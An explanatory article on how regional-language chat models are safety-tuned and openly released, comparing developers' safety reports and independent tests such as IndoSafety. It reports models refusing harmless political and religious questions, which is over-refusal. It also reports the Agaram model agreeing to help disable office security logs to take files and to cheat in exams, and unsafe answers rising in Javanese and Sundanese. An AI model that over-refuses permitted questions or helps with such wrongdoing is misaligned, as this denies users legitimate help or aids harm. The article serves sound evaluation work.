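# Safety tuning and open release of regional-language chat models

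## How regional-language chat models are built and released

A regional-language model is a language model built or adapted mainly to serve one or more non-English languages. The developers include universities, public institutes, start-ups and large technology companies. The languages range from Hindi and Portuguese, with hundreds of millions of speakers, to Māori and Romansh. Many of these developers publish open weights, which means that anyone can download the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) and run or change the model.

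Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, they train a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer requests. Instruction tuning turns the base model into a chat model by training it on example requests and answers. Safety tuning, also done after pretraining, aims to make the chat model refuse or redirect harmful requests. Refusal is therefore a learned behaviour, stored in the same weights as grammar and facts, and further training can change it.

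### Who builds them, and why

Commercial models learn mostly from a few languages. *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Microsoft project for adding languages to existing models, reports that about 90% of the text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, is in twenty languages. In Malawi, one of the countries the project worked on, fewer than 4% of people speak English. Even a widely spoken language can have a neglected variety, such as European Portuguese. *AMALIA Technical Report* (Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which models filled a gap in each of 70 sentences with either a European Portuguese word or a Brazilian one. Google's Gemma 3-12B chose the European word 21% of the time. Amália, which the Portuguese state paid for, chose it 67% to 71% of the time, depending on the version.

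Cost is another motive. Providers usually charge by the token, and a vocabulary designed around English splits text in other scripts into many small pieces. The developers of SeaLLMs, a family of Southeast Asian models from 2023, calculated that ChatGPT then needed about 9 times as many tokens for Thai as for the same content in English, and 17 times as many for Burmese. They brought both ratios below 2 by adding about 16,000 vocabulary entries.

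Governments also want control of data and less dependence on foreign suppliers. Paulo Dimas, who heads the Center for Responsible AI, a Portuguese consortium, told the news agency Lusa that Amália rests on sovereignty over language, culture and data, according to Diário de Notícias' *IA Amália já está disponível em código aberto com reforço de investimento*. By data sovereignty, he meant that sensitive state information stays on local machines. Portugal's prime minister, Luís Montenegro, promised "greater sovereignty and less dependence" at the launch, according to The News International's *Portugal debuts first open-source AI model as Europe pushes for tech sovereignty*. TNW's *Portugal open-sources Amália, its first national AI model* adds, as a reason for openness, that a government that plans to use a model in citizen services and naval decision support will want to be able to audit it.

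The Indian Express' *Sarvam releases open-weight models debuted at AI Summit* (2026) mentions observers who doubt that a model can be sovereign if anyone in the world may modify and distribute it. That depends on what "sovereign" means. Open weights let a ministry run a model on its own computers regardless of what a foreign supplier decides, but they don't give the state exclusive control over it. This independence is also limited because developers may rely on other companies' models to build their own. Simplício and colleagues used Google's Gemma to write training answers, the Chinese model DeepSeek to write safety data, and a third company's classifier to sort that data.

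### Training from scratch

A developer who trains from scratch starts with random parameters and does all the pretraining itself. Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, built Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B this way, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. The company's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports 16 trillion tokens of pretraining text for the smaller model and 12 trillion for the larger. The text includes code, mathematics and general web pages, as well as a substantial share in the ten most-spoken Indian languages. After pretraining, the company used supervised tuning and reinforcement learning. The IndiaAI Mission, a government programme worth 10,372 crore rupees (about 104 billion rupees), provided the computing power.

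The safety advantage is that the developer chooses all the data, so it can filter out abusive or dangerous text before training and knows what went in. But nobody can read trillions of tokens, so the developer has to rely on its choice of sources and automatic filters for both. A developer that chooses all its data may also still get some of it from others. Sarvam's chief executive, Pratyush Kumar, claimed "no data dependency", as quoted in Business Today's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (2026), but the company's post says that the prompts for supervised tuning came partly from open datasets, with the answers written in-house.

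Few languages have enough text to train a chat model from scratch. Zamir and colleagues class a language as low-resource if a large cleaned web collection holds between 5 million and 2 billion words of it, and they consider training from scratch infeasible for such languages. For languages with fewer than 5 million words, they translate the user's text into English, run an existing model on it and translate the answer back, rather than adapting a model.

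### Continued pretraining of a base model

Continued pretraining trains an existing model further on large amounts of text, here to teach it a language. Instruction tuning comes afterwards. Simplício and colleagues built Amália this way from EuroLLM-9B, a European model with 9 billion parameters, by reworking the last phase of its pretraining. They combined EuroLLM's original mixture of 40 billion tokens with 60 billion more, 1.4 billion tokens of synthetic long documents, and 5.8 billion tokens from Arquivo.pt, the Portuguese web archive. The archive text made up roughly one token in twenty, and the whole phase used less than a hundredth as much text as was used to train Sarvam 30B. It took 80 hours on 256 Nvidia H100 processors. An opinion piece, Sábado's *Amália* (2026), calls this the rational strategy for a budget of a few million euros, since training a model of this size from scratch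 would have cost far more than the project had.

A base model has not been trained to refuse harmful requests consistently, though it may imitate refusals that occurred in its pretraining text. Developers who adapt a base model must therefore supply the safety tuning, in the languages their users will write in. They also inherit pretraining data that someone else selected, and how much of it they can inspect depends on the model. Simplício and colleagues list EuroLLM and the Swiss model Apertus among the models whose makers release data and code, while Gemma and Meta's Llama 3.1 are open-weight only.

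### Fine-tuning or merging a chat model

The cheapest way to build a regional-language chat model is to start with one that can already chat and refuse harmful requests. Developers can fine-tune it on examples in the new language. Gervásio-8B, for example, is the chat version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned for European Portuguese. Developers can also merge several related models by combining their parameters arithmetically.

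Zamir and colleagues give the arithmetic for the two languages they adapted by this method, Chichewa and Māori. Let B be a base model, C the chat model that its original developer made from it, and E a language expert, which they obtain by continued pretraining and instruction tuning of B. The merged model is

M = B + a(C − B) + b(E − B)

The difference C − B contains everything that the original developer's tuning changed, including refusals. The difference E − B contains the new language. The positive numbers a and b set how much of each goes into the result. Adding them makes sense because all the models descend from the same B, so a given parameter plays a comparable role in each. Zamir and colleagues write that this preserves the chat model's safety behaviour without further training. That is plausible but not guaranteed, because the two differences can interfere with each other and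 the original developer may never have trained refusals in Chichewa.

In practice, developers mix these routes. AI Singapore, a programme at the National University of Singapore, released two models for eleven languages of its region, described in *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). One was built from the base version of Gemma 2 and the other from the chat version of Llama 3.1. Ng and colleagues found that the Llama-based model lost some of its ability to follow instructions after continued pretraining on 200 billion tokens. The original chat model scored 77.0 on IFEval, an English test of whether answers obey explicit instructions, while the adapted model scored only 62.9 even after a first round of new instruction tuning. The team then tuned it on Southeast Asian data and twice merged the original Llama chat model back in, and the finished model scored 80.4.

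IFEval does not measure refusals, so these scores are only indirect evidence that a chat model's earlier training may not survive. Simplício and colleagues tested this more directly by giving harmful requests in Portuguese to both Gervásio and the Llama model it was built on. Gervásio's unsafe-response rate, the share of test prompts that drew an answer judged harmful, was higher on all three test sets: 12.9% against Llama's 10.8%, 9.4% against 7.4%, and 3.9% against 2.9%. The gaps are small and come from a single pair of models.

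### Safety tuning and guard models

In supervised safety tuning, developers collect harmful requests, pair each with the answer they want, and train the model to give every token of that answer a higher probability. Sarvam AI wrote such a dataset for general and India-specific risks, guided by an internal document on how the model should behave, and added hostile prompts that it found through automated attacks on its own models. For Amália, Simplício and colleagues used a classifier to screen an existing multilingual dataset and kept the requests it marked as unsafe or controversial, along with their safe answers. They then generated more examples in English. The two sets total 22 million tokens, or 0.7% of the supervised training data.

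The examples also determine what counts as harmful. The SeaLLMs team had native speakers adjust answers to local customs and laws, and collected data on topics sensitive in each country. In one example that the team presents as a success, its model declined to discuss an Indonesian question about whether the Quran contains scientific errors, while ChatGPT set out differing views. Other developers would call this over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request.

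Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. For safety, the preferred answer might be a refusal and the rejected one a set of harmful instructions. Developers can also reverse the pair for a harmless question, so that the model learns not to refuse it. The usual method in this field is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let x be the request, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. Let p(y|x) be the probability of an answer under the model in training, and q(y|x) its probability under a frozen copy from before this step. Training lowers the quantity

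−log σ( β [ log( p(y⁺|x) / q(y⁺|x) ) − log( p(y⁻|x) / q(y⁻|x) ) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, each measured against the frozen copy. The constant β controls how closely the model must stay to that copy; for Amália it was 0.1.

Simplício and colleagues trained on 478,000 pairs. For many of these, they drew 32 answers from their own supervised model, scored them automatically, and paired the best with the worst. The safety pairs came from two public datasets and a set they wrote for the Portuguese cultural context. This step took 12 hours on 64 processors. Unsafe-response rates fell from 1.9% to 0.8%, from 3.4% to 1.4%, and from 1.9% to 0.9% on the three test sets. Qwen3Guard, which judged the responses, had also selected part of the safety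 data, so the model may have learned to produce answers that this classifier in particular rates as safe. All the test prompts were harmful, so the figures don't measure over-refusal. They also date from March 2026 and predate the publicly released version.

Qwen3Guard is a guard model, a separate classifier that screens a chat model's inputs or outputs. In a running service, it can block harmful requests before they reach the chat model or hold back harmful answers before they reach the user. Developers also use guard models to sort training data and to mark tests, as the Amália team did. Safety tuning is built into the chat model's weights, but a guard model has to be installed and kept running separately. In amalia-llm's *AMALIA-9B-0626-SFT*, the model card that accompanies the download, the consortium states that safety tuning reduces harmful output but does not eliminate it, and it leaves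 input checks and output filters to the developers of each application.

### Weights, data and hosted access

Developers and newspapers often use "open source" for several kinds of access. Open weights let others run and change a model. Open data let them see what the model was trained on, and repeat or correct the training. With hosted access, users send requests to a computer controlled by the developer or another provider, without getting a copy of the model.

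Sarvam AI presented its two models in February 2026 and released the weights on 6 March under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits commercial use. It also offers both models through its own API, and the larger one through a chat application, Indus. Kanchwala reports in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that the company has since launched Sarvam-105B-1711, an upgraded version of the larger model, at 25 rupees per million output tokens.

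The coordinator of the Amália project had announced a public version for September 2025, but according to ECO's *Modelo de IA Amália continua reservado a investigadores* (2026), only researchers could use the model from then on, through a hosted platform for universities. On 1 July 2026 the consortium published the weights, also under Apache 2.0, together with the datasets for supervised tuning and preference optimisation. There is no public chat service, so anyone who wants to use Amália has to run it or find someone else who does.

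Whether a model is hosted or downloaded determines who can correct its mistakes. The operator of a hosted service can add a guard model overnight, replace a faulty version for every user at once, block an abusive account or close the service. A download is a complete copy that runs on another person's computer without any connection to the developer. The developer can delete the original page and publish a safer version, but existing copies stay unchanged and their owners can pass them on. Outside accounts already distribute copies of Amália. One account, layerx-labs, offers *AMALIA-9B-0626-DPO-GGUF*, a compressed conversion that is about 5.4 gigabytes in one variant and runs in ordinary desktop programs. Another, teex-pt, offers a version with the same name that also changes the default instructions the model receives when the user supplies none.

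A hospital or ministry that runs a model on its own machines keeps its documents away from the developer, but this also prevents the developer from seeing or stopping misuse there. The Amália consortium assigns responsibility for outputs only to those who build applications. The SeaLLMs team likewise asked deployers, the people or organisations that run a published model in a product or service, to do their own safety testing first.

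## What developers report about safety tuning

Developers describe their safety work in model cards and in technical reports, which are research papers on how they built and tested a model. Neither has a fixed format for safety, so the amount of detail varies widely. To decide whether to trust a model's refusals in Thai or Tamil, a deployer needs to know what safety data the model was trained on, which languages that data is in, who wrote it, what the developer tested before release, and which checks remain.

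### SeaLLMs and SeaLLMs 3

The SeaLLMs team at DAMO Academy, a research institute of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, adapted Meta's Llama 2 to eight Southeast Asian languages in 2023. Most of its instruction data came from public English collections, which the team extended to the regional languages automatically. Native speakers supplied a few everyday queries and corrected a few answers, but the model card doesn't give the numbers. The team added its own country-specific safety data because other developers tend to ignore such data and because it can conflict with Western safety data.

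Two of the team's examples concern political speech. One user asks in Vietnamese how to persuade people to support the Republic of Vietnam, the southern state that ceased to exist in 1975. ChatGPT suggested building networks and alliances, while the team's model refused and advised the user to respect the history of modern Vietnam. Another user asks in Thai how to keep the king from ascending the throne. ChatGPT suggested voicing opinions, among other things, while the team's model declined to comment. The team counts both ChatGPT answers as failures because local law punishes the acts in question. By this definition, refusing to discuss the government makes a model safer, though a developer elsewhere might train a model to discuss it.

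Developers often have a strong model such as GPT-4 choose the better answer for preference optimisation. The team considered this too expensive because some Southeast Asian scripts need so many tokens, so it had its own fine-tuned model generate the preference data. As a result, this stage included no outside judgement of what a safe answer in Khmer or Lao looks like.

The team mentions red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke harmful answers), but its model card gives only three example refusals and no unsafe-response rate. The team's test set, Sea-bench, includes safety questions and uses GPT-4 as the grader.

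Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2024) built SeaLLMs 3, which followed versions 2 and 2.5, on Alibaba's own Qwen2. It covers twelve languages, including English and Chinese. The team divided its safety data into general data, which applies in any culture, and country-specific data. Native speakers wrote seed questions and topic lists for the fine-tuning data as a whole, and checked and edited model-generated examples. The paper, *SeaLLMs 3*, reports a measured result but doesn't give the number of safety examples or their languages.

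Zhang and colleagues tested SeaLLMs 3 with malicious questions in five languages from MultiJail, an existing dataset. They translated each answer into English and asked GPT-4o whether it was harmful. The share of safe answers was 92.7% in Chinese, 88.9% in English, 83.8% in Vietnamese, 73.3% in Thai and only 60.0% in Javanese, an average of 79.7%. Alibaba's own chat version of Qwen2 averaged 71.3%. The two models were almost level in English, but SeaLLMs 3 was 16 percentage points better in Javanese and about 10 points better in Thai and Vietnamese. This fits the idea that regional safety data helps most where the original developer's tuning was weakest, although the team also changed many other things.

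The published results don't isolate the effect of the country-specific data. SeaBench, a new test in Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese, includes questions that native speakers wrote about unsafe requests in a local context. But Zhang and colleagues report only overall SeaBench scores, which average safety with nine other kinds of task, such as mathematics and role play.

### What SeaRefuse measures

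SeaLLMs 3 also came with a test called SeaRefuse, which measures whether a model declines questions it has no basis to answer. Half of the questions are about things that don't exist, and the model should decline to answer them. The other half have real answers. The test includes no harmful requests, so despite its name it doesn't measure whether a model refuses them.

Zhang and colleagues score a model by the F1 measure. Let T be the number of unanswerable questions that the model declines, F the number of answerable questions that it wrongly declines, and N the number of unanswerable questions that it answers anyway. Then

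F1 = 2T / (2T + F + N)

The test counts an answer as a refusal if it contains key phrases that linguists chose for each language. A model that answers everything scores 0, and one that refuses everything scores 67%, because the two halves of the test are equal in size, so T equals F and N is zero. SeaLLMs 3 averaged 71.1% on questions written by GPT-4o, only about 4 points above a model that refuses everything, and 81.7% on questions that linguists had refined.

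A model's SeaRefuse score has little to do with how it handles harmful requests. For example, the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3 scored zero on both sets of SeaRefuse questions in Chinese, yet 77.1% of its answers to malicious questions in Chinese were safe.

### SEA-LION from version 3 to version 4.5

Ng and colleagues describe the training of SEA-LION version 3 in detail but do not describe a safety dataset. They first tuned the model on about 9.5 million instruction pairs, mainly English reasoning, mathematics and code. A second round used about 7.3 million pairs, including 5 million that Gemma and Qwen models had generated in Southeast Asian languages. The team then applied preference optimisation, which it calls "helpfulness and preference alignment". Their report refers readers to a model card for the contents of the instruction and preference data.

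The reported tests cover language skills, instruction following, conversation, mathematics and general knowledge, but none uses harmful requests. The regional tests cover four of the eleven languages, because Ng and colleagues found no proper benchmarks for languages such as Lao and Khmer. Refusals in the finished model may well come from the Llama and Gemma chat models that the team merged into it, but the report includes no measurements of refusals.

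The programme built some variants of version 4 on Alibaba models. Computer Weekly's *AI Singapore taps Alibaba Cloud to power Sea-Lion model* describes a variant that combines the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 with AI Singapore's regional data. According to AI Singapore, the variant ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, the programme's own leaderboard for Southeast Asian languages.

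In the model card for a smaller variant, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-8B-VL*, AI Singapore states, "The model has not been aligned for safety," and asks developers and users to do their own safety fine-tuning. The card for a newer and larger model, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, has the same warning. AI Singapore made that model from Qwen3.6-27B by merging and by logit distillation, which trains a model to reproduce another model's probabilities for each next token. Singapore's National Research Foundation funded it, and its MIT licence allows commercial use.

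Despite the warning, these models may still refuse some requests. The smaller one starts from a chat model and may have kept part of Alibaba's safety tuning, but AI Singapore takes no responsibility for preserving it. The warning is clear, and a deployer can act on it, for example by adding a guard model, which AI Singapore develops separately. The version 3 report, by contrast, does not state that there was no safety test.

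SEA-LION has also had some outside testing. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*, from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, describes an exercise it ran with nine partner institutes. Participants tried to draw cultural stereotypes out of four models, in English and in regional languages. The SEA-LION entry was a version 3 model built on Gemma 2, and its identifier marks it as the base version, so the exercise gives little information about whether the chat model refuses harmful requests.

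### Evon v3.3

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes Evon v3.3, which the Indian company Gnani.AI published in October 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence. Evon adapts an Nvidia base model to eight Indian languages. Because Gnani.AI started from a base model, it had to do the safety tuning itself.

During continued pretraining, an automatic filter rejected Indian-language documents with too much unsafe or sexual content. For instruction tuning, "safety and domain-specialized" examples made up about 1% of 15.2 million rows, or roughly 150,000. The report counts the two kinds together, so the amount of safety data alone is unknown. It also doesn't state who wrote these examples or how they were divided among languages. Across all the tuning data, 64% of rows were in English, and the Indian-language rows included translations of English material,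 most of which Nvidia had published.

The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training reinforces those that score well. Gnani rewarded four kinds of task, none of which concerned safety: mathematics, well-formed structured data, sequences of office tool calls, and multiple-choice questions. The report's central finding is that behaviour without a reward can disappear at this stage. On one reading test in Indian languages, the share of questions the model answered in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%, because no reward depended on the language of the answer.

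Refusals had no reward either, so they might have weakened in the same way. Raj and colleagues report refusal results only for the finished model, not for the model before reinforcement learning. They do report both for BBQ, an English test of social bias. Some BBQ questions give too little information to identify the person being asked about, and the right response is to say so. Accuracy on these questions fell from 92.3% to 88.7% after reinforcement learning, and measured bias rose from 4.3 to 7.4. On questions with enough information, accuracy rose and bias fell. Raj and colleagues conclude that the model became more willing to commit to an answer.

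The main safety test was IndicSafe, with 5,965 examples in twelve Indian languages. Evon handled 86.5% of them correctly. This figure includes harmless and ambiguous prompts, on which it scored about 98%, a sign that it rarely over-refuses. On harmful instructions it scored 85.6%. Its weakest categories were political manipulation, at 72.5%, and gender and caste discrimination, at 70.3%. The unweighted average of the seven harmful categories is about 80%. The low score on caste may have to do with the translated training data, since safety examples written in English for a worldwide audience probably say little about caste, but the report doesn't test this.

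The results are broken down by category but not by language. Gnani's instruction tuning covered eight Indian languages, so it included no safety examples in at least four of the twelve languages tested. Scores in those languages could be much lower than the average.

Raj and colleagues state that safety learned in one language may not carry over to another script or dialect, or to text that mixes languages. They advise deployers to test safety in the target language and for the intended use before launch, to screen inputs and outputs, and to keep human review for decisions with serious consequences. They also advise testing the exact version that will run in the product, with the same compression and prompt format.

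### Agaram 2.5B

*அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, G and Kezendirane, 2026) describes a small Tamil model trained from scratch. The model was also released in October 2026 under Apache 2.0. Kumaresan led the work at Murai Labs, and G and Kezendirane were volunteers. The report contains much less safety testing than Gnani's but a fuller account of what went wrong.

The first round of instruction tuning included conversations with people in distress. The team repeated each one eight times in the data because a single copy hadn't changed the model's replies. The resulting model still gave tips for cheating in an exam. A volunteer then wrote ten messages as if from people in crisis, and when one described thoughts of self-harm, the model didn't mention a helpline.

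The team responded with three short rounds of extra training. It wrote scenarios for each kind of failure, and Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, wrote the conversations. A script rejected any crisis reply that didn't give the number of Tele-MANAS, an Indian mental-health helpline, in its opening sentences. The model gave the helpline in none of its ten replies to the volunteer's messages after the first round, and in seven of ten after the last. The team doesn't count this improvement as independent evidence because it had trained the model against these same items.

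Refusals improved less. The extra training included 47 examples of refusing to explain how to turn off the security logs on an office laptop, but the model still answered that request. For the released version, the team started again from the base model with a revised dataset that also included refusals for such scenarios. This version still agreed to help a user turn off the logs to take files, and to help someone cheat in an exam. The harm was limited because the model's instructions were wrong, not because of its safety training. It listed menu steps that don't exist on the laptop and gave exam advice that wouldn't have worked.

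Kumaresan and colleagues conclude that safety examples in the training data "are not evidence of safe behaviour". They state that they ran no red-teaming and that none of their observations amounts to a safety evaluation. An AI system, not a person, reviewed the crisis training data. They ask anyone who builds an application to display crisis contacts directly rather than rely on the model, and advise against using it for medical, legal or financial advice. They plan to do a proper safety evaluation next.

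### The reports side by side

The table adds Amália, the Portuguese model whose safety tuning an earlier section described, as a comparison from Europe.

| Model | Safety data | Safety tests before release | Left to the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeaLLMs (2023) | Country-specific; amount not given; native speakers corrected a small part of the tuning data | Three example refusals; safety questions within Sea-bench | Red-teaming, security measures, compliance with local rules |
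| SeaLLMs 3 (2024) | General and country-specific; amount not given; native speakers wrote seed questions and checked examples | 79.7% safe answers on MultiJail, in 5 of 12 languages | No instructions in the report |
| SEA-LION v3 (2025) | None described | None with harmful requests | No instructions in the report |
| SEA-LION v4 8B and v4.5 27B | "Not been aligned for safety" | None cited here | Safety fine-tuning and related security measures |
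| Evon v3.3 (October 2026) | About 1% of tuning rows, including specialist subjects; authors not given | 86.5% accuracy on IndicSafe, in 12 languages without separate scores; BBQ for bias | Target-language tests, screening, human review |
| Agaram 2.5B (October 2026) | Refusals and crisis replies, mostly written by Gemma | Ten crisis messages and informal reading; no red-teaming | Human checking, crisis contacts |
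| Amália (2026) | 0.7% of supervised tokens; selected by a classifier or generated by a model | 0.8% to 1.4% unsafe answers on three Portuguese sets | Input checks and output filters |

The percentages aren't comparable across models. Amália's rate of about 1% unsafe answers and SeaLLMs 3's 20% come from different prompts, languages and judges, and Evon's figure includes harmless requests. A poorly tuned model tested on easy prompts can score better than a well-tuned one tested on hard prompts. The amounts of safety data aren't comparable either, because two of the reports give them in tokens or rows and the others don't give them at all.

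### What a developer's own report cannot establish

Developers choose which tests to run and which results to publish, so a team could try several test sets and report only the most flattering results, and readers couldn't tell. Nothing suggests that any of these teams did so, but most of the reports don't rule it out. Kumaresan and colleagues come closest to ruling it out for their test of conversation quality. They fixed the decision rule in advance, kept 100 prompts away from every model until they had chosen a final version, and listed five ways they departed from their plans. None of the teams describes a comparable procedure for harmful requests.

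Developers can leave languages out of a report without intending to hide them. The MultiJail results for SeaLLMs 3 omit Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Tamil. The share of safe answers ranges from 60% to 93% across the tested languages, so readers can't infer the rate for Khmer from the average. The way people write matters too. During Agaram's four-day public preview, an AI annotator classed 45% of users' messages in the first two days as Tanglish, which is Tamil in Latin letters, often mixed with English. Only 13% were in Tamil script, so a safety test with neatly written Tamil prompts would have missed most of what these users typed.

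Most of the scores also depend on another language model as the judge. For SeaLLMs 3, GPT-4o judged from a translation, in which a slur or coded phrase may no longer be recognisable. The country-specific part is harder, because judging it requires knowledge of what is illegal or offensive in Thailand. Such judges are also inconsistent. When Kumaresan and colleagues had Kimi K3 mark the same 100 replies four times, it rated 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them usable. That test measured general quality, but scores from a single pass over a small set of harmful requests could vary just as much.

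Outsiders can check some of this work when developers publish their data, as they did for Amália and Apertus. Anyone who reads Portuguese can see from Amália's safety examples what the model was trained to refuse. The Agaram release omits the test prompts, the replies and the judge's verdicts, so readers can't check those results.

A report may also describe a different version from the one people run. Amália's figures predate the public release. Agaram comes in compressed versions for ordinary computers, and its team compared replies from these versions with the full model's on eight prompts. The 8-bit version gave the same reply on five prompts and the 4-bit version on none. A differently worded reply isn't necessarily less safe, but readers can't assume that the full model's refusal rate applies to a compressed copy.

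Finally, publishing a model's harmful answers can make it look worse than its competitors. The documents show two harmful answers from Agaram and none from SEA-LION version 3, because Agaram's team looked for such answers and published them, while SEA-LION's team reported no test that could have found any.

### The small developer's reply

Small teams can answer that they lack the money and data for the testing that critics want. Agaram cost about $13,900 in computing credits and paid services. That total includes an earlier model and about $4,765 for the main pretraining run. The Agaram team writes that three people could not read hundreds of replies for every version, so they used an automatic judge. The instruction data that the SeaLLMs team found was mainly in English. If developers had to meet large companies' testing standards before release, some languages might have no open model,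 and their speakers would keep using foreign models that nobody has tested in those languages either.

This argument has some force for training data and large evaluations, but it is weaker for small tests. Kumaresan wrote 498 prompts by hand to measure conversation quality, so the team could also have written a hundred harmful requests in Tamil and Tanglish, though this would have taken someone's time. Ready-made tests have also become easier to find. In the same month, Gnani could run almost 6,000 examples in twelve Indian languages. For Lao or Khmer, the lack of data remains an obstacle.

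The cost argument also applies less to some developers in the table. Alibaba and AI Singapore are not small, and Gnani's report lists about 17,000 processor-hours for instruction tuning alone. Generating an answer to each IndicSafe prompt would take a tiny fraction of that. These developers could have scored each language separately and compared the results with scores from before the last training stage at little extra expense.

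If a model's developer leaves the tests to deployers, every deployer has to repeat work that the developer could do once for all of them. The Agaram team expects students and independent developers to run its model on computers without a graphics processor, and few of them will be able to assemble a Tamil red team. Deployers still have to test for their own use, because a developer can't foresee whether its model will be used in a school, a bank or a clinic. But a basic refusal test in each supported language doesn't depend on the use, and the model's developer is in the best position to run it.

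## Safety tests of released models in their own languages

Anyone who downloads a model can test its refusals without asking the developer. Outsiders can also give several models the same prompts and have the same judge score the answers, which makes the scores comparable, unlike developers' own figures. *IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar et al., 2025) did this with ten models and five language varieties of Indonesia.

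### Prompts written for Indonesia

The team, from Universitas Indonesia and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, began with two English collections of harmful requests. It translated them by machine and rated a sample of 100. One collection read awkwardly in Indonesian, and the other was full of foreign names and institutions. A native speaker then edited the prompts, for example replacing an American social security number with the NIK, the Indonesian identity number, and a demeaning question about Africans with one about Papuans.

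The translated English collections lacked risks specific to Indonesia, so the team also wrote 321 prompts about the country. Their subjects include religious insults, ethnic stereotypes, separatism, disputed history, the supernatural, and misuse of Pancasila, the state's founding ideology. The team used QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, to generate more prompts in the same style. It could not use GPT-4o or DeepSeek R1 because their safety filters blocked the task. The team checked all the generated prompts by hand. The finished collection has 2,514 prompts in formal Indonesian, of which 1,042 are specific to the country.

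Indonesians also write in colloquial Indonesian and in regional languages. The team therefore selected 500 prompts from all categories and produced five versions of each: formal Indonesian, colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. GPT-4o drafted the colloquial versions, Google Translate drafted the regional ones, and native speakers corrected the drafts. All five versions contain the same request, so a gap between their scores should come from the language.

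GPT-4o also judged the answers. For each type of risk, it went through a short list of yes-or-no questions, and a single yes made the answer count as unsafe. The unsafe-response rate therefore includes not only help with crimes but also false statements, answers on matters best left to a doctor or lawyer, and accounts of supernatural practices that don't mention the lack of scientific evidence.

### Unsafe answers in Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese

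Four of the ten models are regional and the other six are general. SeaLLMs 3, SEA-LION 3 and Sailor2 serve Southeast Asia, and SahabatAI, which its developers adapted from Google's Gemma 2, serves Indonesia. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o judged unsafe. The first column of figures covers the 2,014 formal prompts outside the set of 500, and the remaining columns cover versions of the 500. A dash marks a language that the team left out because the model doesn't support it.

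| Model | Type | Other formal prompts | Formal | Colloquial | Javanese | Sundanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sailor2 8B | Regional | 36.7 | 40.2 | 32.8 | 39.2 | 35.6 |
| SahabatAI 9B | Regional | 19.3 | 13.6 | 19.8 | 26.6 | 34.8 |
| SEA-LION 3 | Regional | 13.3 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 25.0 | 25.8 |
| SeaLLMs 3 7B | Regional | 8.5 | 7.2 | 9.2 | 14.0 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 24.4 | 19.8 | 19.8 | – | – |
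| Qwen2.5 7B | General | 21.1 | 15.0 | 18.2 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 14B | General | 11.4 | 11.4 | 13.2 | – | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | General | 5.2 | 4.4 | 4.8 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | General | 11.6 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 11.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | General | 8.6 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 13.6 |

Sailor2 was the least safe model in every column, so the team later chose it for retraining. Gemma 2 was the safest in Indonesian, at about 5%. But SeaLLMs 3, also a regional model, stayed below 10% in Indonesian, about level with Claude 3 Haiku and well below Llama 3.1. Its country-specific safety data may have helped.

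SahabatAI's rate in Indonesian was three to four times that of Gemma 2, the model it descends from. The developers' adaptation may have weakened the refusals, though controlled experiments can test that more directly. The team didn't run Gemma 2 in Javanese or Sundanese, so the results don't show whether the adapted model or the original is safer in those languages. The paper is also inconsistent about which version of SEA-LION it tested. Its results label the model as the 9-billion-parameter version, but its list of models gives the identifier of the 8-billion-parameter one, which descends from Llama.

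SahabatAI and SEA-LION gave unsafe answers more often in Javanese and Sundanese than in formal Indonesian when asked for help with illegal or unethical acts or with disinformation. Of the 125 such requests in each language version, SahabatAI answered 8.0% unsafely in formal Indonesian, 19.2% in Javanese and 30.4% in Sundanese. For SEA-LION, the rates were 4.8%, 13.6% and 22.4%. This is the clearest warning for regional models, because both models are presented as serving Javanese and Sundanese, and nearly any developer would want a model to refuse these requests.

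Azmi and colleagues also conclude that colloquial Indonesian makes models less safe, but the evidence for this is weaker. SahabatAI's rate was 6 percentage points higher in colloquial than in formal Indonesian, but most other models differed by 3 points or less, and Sailor2 was 7 points safer in the colloquial version.

A model may also fail on different prompts in different languages. The team compared the language versions in pairs. Of the prompts that drew an unsafe answer in at least one version of a pair, only about a third did so in both for SahabatAI, and about half for Sailor2. A developer who tests in formal Indonesian and fixes every failure found there will therefore miss many of the failures in Javanese.

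Sailor2's score may partly reflect the length of its answers. Its answers to the formal prompts averaged about 2,150 characters, compared with 337 for SeaLLMs 3, and a longer answer gives the judge, GPT-4o, more statements to object to. GPT-4o judged 61% of Sailor2's answers to misinformation prompts unsafe. But length can't explain everything, because Gemma 2 was the safest model with answers of about 1,000 characters, and Sailor2 also gave unsafe answers to 31% of the requests for help with wrongdoing.

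### General models in twelve South Asian languages

Tests in other regions provide less evidence about regional models. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), which Gnani later used to test Evon, covers twelve languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Odia and Nepali, but the ten models tested in the paper are all general-purpose. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, who work at Oracle, had researchers write 500 prompts in English on topics such as caste, religion, health and politics, and had native speakers translate them. Of the 500 prompts, 125 are harmless and 45 are deliberately ambiguous. Each model answered all 500 in every language, for a total of 6,000.

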